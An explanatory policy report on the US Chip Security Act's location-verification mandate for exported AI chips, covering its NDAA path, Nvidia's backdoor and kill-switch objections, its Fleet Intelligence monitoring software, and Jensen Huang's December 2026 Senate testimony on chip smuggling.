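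In August 2025, Huizenga first tried to add the Chip Security Act to that year's defense bill, the NDAA, through a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The amendment did not become law, and the act did not get a committee vote until March 2026.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, almost certainly by a vote of 42–0. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives that count, and the official action line, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, records a vote "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0". Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote that day, which the committee may have held earlier in the same meeting.

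Some of the bill's outside supporters want tighter controls, and others hope it will lead to more exports. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a national security advocacy group, emphasizes that the bill would make smuggling to China harder. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location verification, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which encourages buyers to turn to Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more diversion. The June text would provide an early test of this second argument by requiring Commerce to give Congress, within 210 days, any recommendations for relaxing controls on chips that carry the safeguards.

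Companies that sell location checks, such as GeoComply, also have a financial reason to support a mandate. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper by GeoComply and ASF, argues that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to compare a chip's declared destination with its real location. The Super Micro allegations fit that description, but GeoComply's financial interest makes it a poor judge of whether location checks should be compulsory.

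The bill's best chance of becoming law is now the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 the Office of Sen. Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
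- The MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines and give US allies 150 days to adopt matching controls.

China's government quickly condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). In mid-October, the House and Senate still had separate defense bills, one passed by the full House and the other from the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

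Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, could still have held up the agreement. His committee has had Cotton's bill since May 2025 and has not voted on it. On December 3, 2026, Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that they could release the defense bill within days.

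Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the negotiators have kept the flexible version. Only the final text, which isn't out yet, can confirm that, and the wording could still change. Last year's negotiators left another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. The deadlines start only after both chambers pass this year's defense bill and the president signs it.

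## What does Nvidia object to, and what has it built?

Nvidia has opposed a legal mandate while building software that does much of what the Chip Security Act's supporters want. The company and its industry object mainly that compulsory controls would make chips less secure, that they would drive buyers to foreign rivals, and that nobody has shown they work at scale. The strength of the security objection depends on what the controls would do.

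### Is a location check a backdoor?

In August 2025 Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies him as David Reber Jr., a former US government cybersecurity official. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips have neither and should never have them, because building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

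His main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted users' messages, but the government could decrypt them using stored copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws that made tampering possible, and the government's access made users trust the system less.

The comparison fits a kill switch well, because someone would have to hold the credentials for turning chips off, and a thief who got them could shut down data centers in many countries. It fits a timed challenge badly, because a landmark can check a chip's signature without knowing the chip's secret key, so there is no store of copied keys to steal. The reply also reveals nothing about the chip's work. An attacker who took over a landmark could falsify a chip's location, but could not use the landmark to read the chip's data or stop it.

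Telemetry is software that reports readings such as a chip's temperature and power use, and it falls between the two. It doesn't give anyone control of the chip, but it reveals more than a timed reply does. A competitor who obtained the readings could see how heavily a company was using its hardware.

The Chip Security Act treats these functions differently:

| Function | Bills as introduced | June 2026 text |
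|---|---|---|
| Answering a timed challenge | location verification required, method left to Commerce | permitted, as one of four kinds of mechanism |
| Reporting telemetry | not required at first | not required, but Commerce could accept it as an "other" mechanism |
| Disabling a chip remotely | not required at first; Commerce had to study ways to change how smuggled chips function | not required; that study is gone |

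So Reber was arguing mostly against something the bill did not immediately require, though he had some reason to worry in 2025. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the study could have covered slowing chips down or adding a kill switch, and the original bills told Commerce to require any stronger mechanism it found appropriate. The June text removes most of that risk, but it doesn't forbid kill switches. Congress could forbid them without affecting ordinary timing checks, which don't need them.

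The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also raises a problem that would exist even without a kill switch. Nvidia sells the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an enemy who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where sensitive government and military chips are. Any added code can have bugs, including code that only signs a random number. These risks are a good reason to run the check as separate software, which a military data center could leave out and Nvidia could patch. Building the whole check into every chip would make it harder to remove or fix. The chip registry would need protection too, since it would hold the locations of many chips in one place.

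### China and the H20

Nvidia published Reber's post in both Chinese and English, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The week before, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had summoned the company over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits.

*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that says the regulator complained of "serious security issues". The regulator said US AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, but it did not name the experts or publish a test showing either function in an H20. It also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, although Congress had not passed any such requirement.

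The accusation confuses what a chip could do with what it does. Researchers can add software that makes an H100 respond to a timed challenge, and something similar may be possible on an H20, but that doesn't mean Nvidia shipped the H20 with a hidden tracker. A check for chips diverted to China would also be of little use on a chip that was there legally. Nvidia denied that its products contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

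The effect on sales is hard to isolate because the US government had blocked H20 exports in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again, while Chinese officials were encouraging companies to buy domestic chips. Still, the dispute shows why Nvidia would dislike a mandate even if the technology were harmless. Once US law required location checks on some of its chips, Nvidia would find it harder to convince Chinese customers that the others had none.

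### Would buyers go elsewhere?

The industry expects the same problem in other countries. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 3, 2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also warns that a poorly designed law could erode that trust.

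DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes a narrower version of the argument. It accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look as if Washington controlled it. On this view, a customer might accept a tool from Nvidia but distrust the same tool once US law required it.

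Six companies expect the opposite. They wrote to congressional leaders that the bill would "lead to increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They reason that sellers and regulators will approve more deals if they can check where the chips go.

Both sides are predicting how buyers will react, and the reaction probably differs by country. A buyer in China gains nothing from a check designed to keep chips out of China, but a buyer in Malaysia might gain a license. In November 2026, BIS issued rules that require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at International Computer Concepts, an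 Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules were time-consuming for honest customers. But he said that if promising to use Nvidia's location software would help get orders approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

That is only one seller's view, and a seller who wants Nvidia's chips has little reason to criticize its software. But it suggests that customers will judge a location check partly by what they get in return. If the government adds checks without easing any existing restrictions, the industry's warning about lost sales becomes more plausible.

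### Untested or impossible?

Neuffer also called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". "Untested" is mostly fair, because nobody has published results from a large fleet of AI chips. "Infeasible" is harder to defend for a method that already has working prototypes. "On-chip" describes only part of what Congress is considering, because under the June text Commerce could accept inspections or a company's written assurances, neither of which requires changing the chip.

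In a joint letter opposing the bill, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade associations asked Congress to have the industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluate the technology before requiring it. A similar letter said that developers should first validate location verification "at a global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system on a global fleet without deploying it on one. The Fund also quoted Nvidia as having said that software-based verification was "technically feasible to develop", and noted that chips already send out data on temperature and power use.

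The reply is right about the Catch-22, but it doesn't show that the method is ready, because neither existing telemetry nor a prototype shows how often a system would flag the wrong chips. An independent trial on several thousand chips in Southeast Asia would provide much of the missing evidence without requiring a worldwide system.

Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the House bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review on November 12, 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

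Foster wants the bill to pass, and the only account of these conversations is his. It also doesn't specify what "this" meant. Making a chip respond to a challenge is much easier than catching a determined smuggler, and the bill's other options include ordinary inspections. But the account is consistent with the fact that Nvidia already had location software running on customers' chips at the time.

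### What Fleet Intelligence does

Fleet Intelligence, which Reuters reported on in December 2025, is mainly meant to help companies manage large numbers of chips. The location check is an additional use.

The customer installs a program, called an agent, on the servers that hold the chips. The agent collects readings such as power use, temperature, workload and errors, and sends them to an online service that Nvidia hosts, where the customer can view them. Nvidia said in 2025 that the agent could only read this information, not change how a chip ran. According to Martin, who cites a company blog post from May 2026, the service also uses cryptography to check the integrity of the chips. The agent is free and open source, so customers can inspect its code for hidden functions.

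The service estimates location from telemetry and the time that messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Reuters reported that the timing uses servers run by Nvidia, so those servers are the landmarks. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first because they have better attestation features than the older Hopper and Ampere generations. It was looking at options for those older chips, which include the Hopper-generation H100 and H20.

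Publishing the agent's code helps answer the backdoor objection, but it also lets a smuggler alter the agent. Unless the chip itself signs each timed reply, a modified agent on another computer could answer for a smuggled chip. Outsiders can't judge how well Fleet Intelligence resists cheating until Nvidia explains this part of the design.

A more basic weakness was that the software was optional, so a smuggler could simply not install it. Nvidia could not treat missing location data as suspicious, because many honest customers had not installed it either. The software could help a company find chips that an employee or reseller had moved without permission, but not if the company itself was smuggling them.

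### From option to requirement

Nvidia began to change this in late 2026. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence "for non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

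The requirement is narrower than some headlines suggest, because it depends on the customer's type of business and home country. Nvidia did not extend it to US cloud companies with data centers abroad, or to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly ordered its servers as if for its own use, and a smuggler who told Nvidia the same story might not have to install anything.

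Nvidia's passage on Fleet Intelligence also gives no start date or penalty for refusing, and doesn't specify whether the requirement covers chips that customers already have, so it's unclear how strict the rule is. A rule for new orders would be fairly easy to enforce, since Nvidia could decline to sell. Enforcing the requirement on older chips would be harder, especially if customers bought them through a server builder or reseller.

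BIS also might not see the results as they came in. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their products' identity and location "for BIS audits", which suggests that customers would produce the evidence when BIS asked for it. A customer with something to hide could delay handing it over. The June text of the Chip Security Act allows a reporting duty that could make such delays harder.

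Even so, the announcement weakens two of the industry's objections. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, which shows that a company can run monitoring software on a large fleet, but not that the location results are accurate. If the check wrongly flagged one chip in a thousand, a fleet of that size would produce about 100 false leads. Nvidia has not published its actual error rate.

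Nvidia's objection based on consent is weaker too. In 2025, Reber distinguished dangerous hardware controls from "optional software features, controlled by the user". Fleet Intelligence is still software, but it will no longer be optional for the neoclouds, so Nvidia can no longer argue that customers must be free to refuse. It can still argue that software is safer than a hardware control, and that a company can update its own policy faster than Congress can amend a law.

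Nvidia has not endorsed the Chip Security Act, though. In the same announcement, it supported legislation to back the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips, but offered only to work with Congress and the administration on smuggling. It had lobbied the White House against the chip measures in the defense bill as recently as September.

### Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He had left the post in November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later, and Nvidia's November 30 announcement lists him as president and CEO.

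Huang told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged that the company's chips were being smuggled into China, after long denying it. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and had not knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that would divert them.

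Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pointed to a "very complicated" supply chain, in which computer companies build Nvidia's chips into larger systems, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). That complexity is also a strong argument for checking chips after delivery.

The senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the US government is investigating for possible diversion to China. Mollman reports that Huang said Nvidia's inspections had left the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

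A location check could have helped with those boxes only if the chips were switched on and Megaspeed had installed the software, which was not yet available when Nvidia cut the company off.

Huang presented Fleet Intelligence to the committee as a technology that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". This is a much stronger claim than Nvidia made in 2025, when it promoted the software mainly as a way to manage chips. The new claim makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that the technology is too immature for any legal requirement.

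Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Under its current policy, Nvidia decides which customers must install the software and what happens if they refuse, and it could relax those rules whenever they began to cost it sales. A law would take that choice away and also apply to Nvidia's competitors.
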